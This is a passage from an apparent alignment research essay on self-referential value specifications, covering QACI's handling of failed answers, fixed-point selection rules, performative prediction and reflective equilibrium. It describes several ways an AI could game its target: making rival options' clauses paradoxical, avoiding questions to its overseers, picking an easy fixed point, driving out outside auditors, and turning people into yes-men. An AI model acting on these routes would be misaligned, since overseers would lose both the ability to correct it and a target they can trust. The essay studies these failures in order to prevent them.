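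A low default, in turn, can reward an AI for making rival options paradoxical. Suppose two AIs each propose a plan, a program picks the plan with the higher value, and each AI gets a reward if its own plan wins. The plans are worth 0.6 and 0.4. If gaps count as 0, the second AI can win by making the clause for the first plan paradoxical. A single AI that just takes the highest-valued option has no such motive, because lowering one value cannot raise the maximum. It does have this motive if its score measures its lead over the next-best option. For example, if it chooses a plan worth 0.4 over one worth 0.35, it can increase its lead from 0.05 to 0.4 by making the clause for the other plan paradoxical.

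A low default for missing values also gives the AI a reason to prevent gaps. This may be useful if the AI drains the ground under a building as a result, but less so if it stops people from editing a clause because the edit might be circular.

Referring unresolved questions to people doesn't remove these incentives. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that could ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earned 10 under the banker target, collecting a stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor target, and each step subtracted 0.1. Until the robot asked, its target was an equal mixture of the two. In one version, both parents would always have answered "doctor". The robot learned to take the money without asking, because this earned 4.9 under the mixed target (half of 10, minus 0.1 for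 the step), far more than it could earn after hearing the answer. Under the doctor target, the same behaviour earned −0.1. A second robot, whose target was whatever its mother would have said if asked, went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Likewise, an AI that gives unresolved clauses a high default value may learn not to resolve them.

### Failed answers in QACI

QACI drops answers that evaluate to ∅ and scales up the others. In Leake and Persson's formulas, this rescaling happens separately for each hypothesis about where the question lies. *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* justifies this step on the grounds that a hypothesis should not count for less just because its answers are harder to find, since people may need long and complicated deliberations to produce them.

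This step also hides how many answers failed. Suppose that under one hypothesis, answers with 70% of the weight assign 1 to action Y and 0 to action X, and the other 30% assign the reverse. Many of the answers for Y rely on shared notes, and someone adds a circular definition to those notes. If this makes answers for Y with 60% of the total weight evaluate to ∅, 30% still favours X and 10% favours Y. Dividing by the remaining 40% gives X 75% and Y 25%. Leake and Persson do not discuss such a case. The result is an inference from their published definitions and assumes that the evaluator returns ∅ for paradoxical answers.

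Within this hypothesis, rescaling does not affect which action is ahead, since X would also lead by 0.3 to 0.1 if failed answers counted as 0. It matters when QACI combines several hypotheses. Add a second hypothesis with the same weight, under which no answer fails and Y leads by 70% to 30%. With a simple average, the scores are:

| Treatment of failed answers | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
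| Drop and rescale, as in QACI | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Count as 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Count as 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Only QACI's treatment selects X, because the 40% that survives under the first hypothesis counts as much as all the answers under the second. If only one answer survived, with a millionth of the weight, it would determine its hypothesis's entire contribution. If no answer survives, the hypothesis contributes nothing.

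The AI itself has little opportunity to exploit this. QACI places the question before the AI's launch and favours answers that appear soon after the question, so the AI's action should come too late to make them fail. People who take part in the deliberation, or other AIs, are more likely to cause trouble. The dialogue suggests having the person set up many overlapping calls, so that later calls can detect a failed one and use the output of its neighbours. This protects the steps of the deliberation, but not the final answer. The designers could also refuse to run the AI if more than, say, 10% of the weight fails, though anyone who controlled that much weight could then block the launch.

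### Removing the incentive

An AI is indifferent to creating a gap in an option's value only if it treats the option as having the same value with the gap as without it. No fixed default guarantees this, because if the AI can create gaps in two options with grounded values of 0.4 and 0.7, the default would have to equal both.

Dropping the paradoxical cases can also reward an AI for creating paradoxes. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes "effective disbelief", which makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. The designers remove the cases in which the event happens and rescale the probabilities of the rest, much as QACI does with answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke state the method for events whose probability the agent cannot affect. If the AI can make the levee plan's clause paradoxical whenever the levee fails, the method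 removes all the failures, and the plan's expected value rises from 0.5 to 1. Any default value below 1 would give the AI a smaller reward for creating the paradox.

Another of their methods, the *policy counterfactual*, is more promising. They imagine a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear one. The robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. The policy counterfactual makes the later reward depend instead on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

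The designers could evaluate every clause as if the AI had followed a fixed default policy, such as leaving the site alone. Softening the ground would then change no values, so the AI would have no reason to do it. But the evaluation would also ignore real changes, so an AI that flooded a building site would still value the building as if the site were dry. If the designers used the counterfactual value only for options with missing values, the AI would again have an incentive to make clauses paradoxical. For example, if its other actions had reduced an option's value from 0.9 to 0.2, it could restore the 0.9 by also making that option's clause paradoxical.

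Counterfactual evaluation also limits what people can correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the method does not suit designs in which people need actual control over the event. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it to its own advantage. To prevent this, the designers must decide a great deal in advance.

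The simplest way to do so is to evaluate the specification once, before the AI starts, and permanently exclude every option that has a gap at that point. The AI then cannot gain or lose anything by creating paradoxes later. But it also loses options that had a gap only because some fact was not yet known. If nobody has tested the soil by then, the AI can never carry out the audit, even if the ground turns out to be firm.

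## When several evaluations fit and the AI can influence which one holds

A specification that no assignment fits is visibly broken once someone finds the loop. One that several assignments fit can pass every check and still give the AI a target that nobody wanted. Suppose a file contains two clauses about who should inspect the AI's work:

- Keeping the outside auditors is good iff replacing them with the AI's own software is not good.
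- Replacing the auditors with the AI's own software is good iff keeping them is not good.

Each clause is sensible, since someone has to inspect the work and one inspector is enough. In one fixed point, keeping the auditors is good and replacing them is not, while the other reverses these verdicts. Both fit the file perfectly, so a consistency check cannot distinguish the target the authors intended from the one they feared. A file with twenty independent pairs like this has 2²⁰ (about a million) fixed points. If the AI runs the search for a consistent assignment, or can affect what the search finds first, it can pick the assignment that is easiest to satisfy.

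In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) describe an agent whose goal is to reach a fixed point. A function p from choices to outcomes represents the agent's situation, and the agent is content with x if p(x) = x. If p(x) = −x, only 0 satisfies the agent, whereas any number does if p is the identity function. Where p has no fixed point, they stipulate that the agent is equally satisfied with any outcome. They built the model for economic behaviour, but it would be an alarming design for an AI, because the agent would accept anything when faced with either a truth-teller or a liar. It could also satisfy its goal by changing its situation so that p(x) = x for every x.

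The situation an AI can influence may include people. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that must satisfy human preferences but can change them through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. It might turn people into fanatics with particular values, or into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. Under the rule "x is good iff this person approves of x", a yes-man would make anything the AI proposes count as good. The essay abandons one proposed defence because AIs with many different goals would all have reason to create yes-men. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values have a motive to steer that learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

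### Stopping when nothing seems wrong

Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that a process can settle on a bad fixed point even if the AI doesn't interfere. His main example is *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their moral judgements and principles to one another until they no longer want to change either. The only test for stopping is that their morality meets its own standards. They hope that decent starting values will lead to decent final ones, but the test doesn't compare the two. Armstrong thinks such processes have many possible end points, so all we know about the one they reach is that it is stable.

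Errors make matters worse because a process that reaches a stable state by mistake stays there. Armstrong imagines someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping one is easier. Once it is gone, nothing conflicts with the other, and the person has no reason to bring it back. Similarly, someone who explores a possible future world could become so taken with it that they overwrite their objections to it.

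The truth-teller shows the same effect under revision. If an error changes its verdict, later revisions keep the changed verdict. Similarly, if each round of reflection has a 1% chance of wrongly dropping an important value, and nothing ever restores it, the chance of losing it is 63% after 100 rounds and over 99% after 500. Proposals that rely on a very long deliberation, such as Christiano's and QACI, therefore need the error rate to fall as the deliberation goes on, or some way to recover lost values.

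Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: prevent errors along the way, specify most of the values beforehand, stay close to the starting point, or work out what bad end points look like and avoid them. A commenter proposed a version of the last, a rule that resolving an inconsistency may never make a morality simpler. Armstrong had similarly suggested requiring about the same complexity as human values. But another commenter pointed out that someone with separate moral rules for people of different races would simplify their morality by applying one set to everyone, an improvement the rule would block.

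Others in the discussion doubted that values should converge. Societies have never reached a final set, and one commenter suggested asking how we want values to change instead of where they should end up. This removes the danger of stopping too early. But an AI that needs a target then has to use the values of some particular moment, and the choice of moment is another thing it could influence.

Christiano encountered the problem of self-approval when he later reworked his definition of utility. The newer version scores each future the AI might bring about by, roughly, what the people living in it want to happen next. The future scores badly if their AI can't deliver that. He noticed that people who had grown wiser might see that something in their past had gone wrong but not report it, because doing so would count against the future in which they exist. They might also look for signs that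 a future was "theirs" and prefer it for that reason. The people in each possible future would then approve of their own, and he did not think it was clear how to handle this.

### The 2012 exchange

In the discussion of Christiano's original proposal of April 2012, one commenter worried that the AI might influence the hypothetical person who defines its utility, getting them to write a definition that was easy to maximise. This could happen only if the person worked out what the AI would do, but the commenter came to regard this possibility as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

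Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI has no such influence if the inner process ignores it. He called this a kind of reverse AI box problem, in which the people are inside the box and should keep the AI outside from influencing them. The process should therefore take no input and deliver its result blindly. It should also avoid running the outer AI inside itself, for the same reason it should avoid running any other unsafe AI.

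Christiano disagreed. "Of course, once you are powerful enough you let the AGI in", he wrote, "because this is how you control it." (The AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the outer AI.) He saw no real difference between letting it in and writing a utility function that refers to it. Nesov replied that the AI is supposed to control the utility *value*, since that is what acting on a target means, but it should not control the researchers who write the definition. Another participant suggested that Christiano would treat even this restriction as a safety heuristic, which the researchers could discard once they knew enough theory to partially simulate the AI and safely predict what it would do under various definitions.

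Suppose the person can write either a demanding definition, under which the AI can score at most 0.7, or an easy one, under which it can score 1. The person would like to write the demanding one, but thinks it would be useless if the AI ignored it.

- If the AI would work towards either definition, the person predicts this and writes the demanding one. The AI scores 0.7.
- If the AI would ignore a demanding definition, the person predicts this and writes the easy one. The AI scores 1 and never has to ignore anything.

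Each prediction is correct, so both outcomes are consistent, and an AI that compares scores prefers the second. If the person refuses to predict the AI, the demanding definition is already fixed and the AI does best by working towards it, so Nesov's rule leaves only one outcome. But the person then cannot check what the AI would do with the definition, which is a serious loss if the definition contains a mistake. Christiano's answer keeps that check, but it works only if the people inside can predict the AI without giving in to it.

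The second outcome resembles successful blackmail, which also came up in *An argument against indirect normativity*. That paper reported, without describing it, a new objection that Christiano agreed was serious. One reply was that blackmail threatens many AI designs, whether or not they specify values indirectly. Another was that the team inside the definition could notice any problem that we can notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they understood it. Armstrong's argument gives some reason for caution about the second reply, because the team must notice the problem before their deliberation settles.

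### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Researchers in machine learning have studied a simpler loop of this kind. When a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and separate two goals that coincide for ordinary predictions:

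- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that result from using that model.

In their coin example, a feature X is 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model predicts 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts about 83%, although the true probability is then about 77%. But its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

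Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model. The loss must be smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, and a small change in the model must have only a small effect on the data. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round, as it did with discounting. In the coin example the factor is 0.2, and θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, towards 0.25. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. Another theorem shows that, under similar conditions, all stable and optimal models lie close together.

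A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to cases where several institutions retrain at once and where models are trained partly on the output of earlier models. In the second case, retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar results for language models. These results are reassuring when influence is weak, but an AI that shapes the opinions of the people who define its target may have strong influence, and then several stable points can exist.

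Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, since f(p) = p for each. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the actual probability, a forecast that starts below 60% moves towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves towards 90%. A small early error near 60% can therefore determine whether the bank survives.

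Suppose instead that the AI chooses its forecast to maximise its score. A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting their true beliefs, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. For the bank, this gives:

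| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3% | about 8% | 0.84 |
| 100% | about 95% | 0.89 |

The quadratic rule ranks the two honest forecasts equally, although one probably saves the bank and the other probably ruins it. It gives the highest score to an AI that announces that a run is certain, a forecast that is both inaccurate and disastrous. The rule does not account for whether a run would be bad.

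Oesterheld and colleagues prove that dishonest optima are normal. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores higher. Under mild assumptions about how outcomes depend on forecasts, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also bound the error. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, let L_G limit how steeply G changes, and let γ be the least amount by which it curves. If L_f limits how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, then for a best forecast p

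distance between p and f(p) ≤ L_f × L_G / γ.

If the AI's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to honest as they like when there are two outcomes, but not when there are three or more. In simulations of a simple setting, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

Other ways of training the forecaster, such as repeated retraining and prediction markets, do lead to fixed points or come close. This restores honesty but doesn't determine which honest forecast the AI will publish. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a forecasting AI to ignore its own influence. Failing that, they would want it to choose good fixed points over bad ones, or want people to use it only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

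### Rules for selecting a fixed point

The designers of a value specification can also decide in advance how to select among fixed points. Four simple rules treat the auditors as follows:

| Rule | Result for the auditors |
|---|---|
| Kripke's least fixed point | no verdict on either option |
| What all complete fixed points share | exactly one option is good, but not which |
| Choice by the authors | keep the auditors, if the authors notice the loop |
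| Fixed order of evaluation | whichever option comes first in the file is good |

Using the least fixed point leaves no choice among evaluations for anyone to influence. But it gives the AI no guidance on whether to keep the auditors, so the designers need a separate rule for missing values, and that rule creates its own incentives. The AI can also still influence the facts. Suppose the specification made replacing the auditors good iff keeping them is not good *or the auditors have resigned*. While the auditors stay, neither option has a value. If they resign, replacing them becomes good and keeping them does not. An AI that wanted its own software to take over would then have a reason to make the auditors' work unbearable, and the resulting verdict would still be grounded.

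A rule that accepts only the verdicts shared by all fixed points adds nothing to Kripke's least fixed point. It can add verdicts if we count only the complete fixed points, which classify every option as good or not good. But then someone can gain a verdict by adding a clause that eliminates the alternatives, as the contributor did with the Curry clause for option z. A single liar clause eliminates all the complete fixed points and makes the rule useless.

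The designers can supply the information that the file lacks. Twenty independent pairs have about a million fixed points, but the designers need to make only twenty decisions, each of which may be easy. However, they have to find the loops, and if other clauses connect the pairs, it can be impossible to settle them one at a time. Relying on the designers also gives up part of the appeal of indirect specification, which was that they could define a target without knowing what it contains. If the AI is already running when they decide, it can try to persuade them.

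The evaluator can apply the clauses in a fixed order. It starts with nothing good, goes through the clauses in file order and uses each new verdict immediately. If the clause about keeping the auditors comes first, keeping them is good, because replacing them is not yet good. The next clause then makes replacing them not good, and further rounds change nothing. If the evaluator revised both clauses at once from the same start, the verdicts would flip together forever. The fixed order gives a definite result, but the only reason for it is the order of the lines, and contributors would compete to have their clauses evaluated early. Drawing the order at random after the file closes prevents this competition, but it gives each pair an even chance of the wrong verdict, so all twenty would come out right about once in a million draws. A fixed order can also miss a solution that exists, since the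 contributor's Curry clause can keep flipping as it did under ordinary revision.

Armstrong has suggested a more cautious response for distant futures in which human preferences would be ambiguous, such as one full of imperfect copies of people's minds. The AI could avoid such futures instead of working out which reading of our preferences applies to them. This seems reasonable when the alternatives are familiar and acceptable. It doesn't help with the auditors, where the AI has to choose one of two actions. A contributor could also keep the AI away from any future by making the preferences about that future ambiguous.

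### People who reject the values computed for them

Armstrong's own worry about self-reference is more practical. Suppose an AI works out a person's preferences and tells them, "These are your true preferences." He expects many people to answer that no machine will tell them what they want, and that their real preferences are subtly different. If the AI corrects its account, they may object to the new one for the same reason. If the specification requires the person to accept an account after hearing it, no account is right for someone who rejects every one.

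Imagine that the AI reports how much weight a person gives to adventure as opposed to security, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reported weight is below 0.5, the person insists on 0.1 more, and otherwise on 0.1 less. No report satisfies them. The rules for liar clauses can handle this in their usual ways:

- Kripke's procedure leaves the weight without a value.
- Repeated revision from 0.45 alternates between 0.45 and 0.55.
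- Replacing the jump in the person's reaction with a slope makes 0.5 acceptable, as Brouwer's theorem guarantees for any continuous reaction on such a scale.

The value 0.5 comes from the point where the person's objection changes direction, and may have little to do with how much they want adventure. A person who rejects every possible report must also have a jump somewhere in their reactions, so smoothing out that jump changes the attitude the AI is trying to respect.

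Defining a person's preferences at a given time removes the logical circularity. Armstrong's plan defines combined preferences this way, so the AI can use those the person had before it reported anything, and their reaction to the report belongs to a later time. But the person still objects, and the AI must either act against their present wishes or update its account and face the next objection.

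Armstrong once considered letting the AI steer people subtly towards the computed values, if the designers were confident that those values were safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would rebel even more and trust the AI less. Steering people would also let the AI influence its own target, which is what makes multiple fixed points dangerous. Elsewhere Armstrong suggests that people might agree to freeze their preferences under the AI's partial guidance. Their consent matters, but the guidance could affect which preferences they freeze.

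Some objections of this kind may not be paradoxical. A person who says "no machine will tell me what I want" may mainly want to make the decision. An AI can respect that wish by offering several accounts that fit the evidence about equally well and letting the person choose, though whoever draws up the list keeps some influence over the result. If the person would reject the account they chose simply because a machine offered it, an evaluation rule can assign a value to the resulting clause, but it does not determine whether the AI should overrule them.
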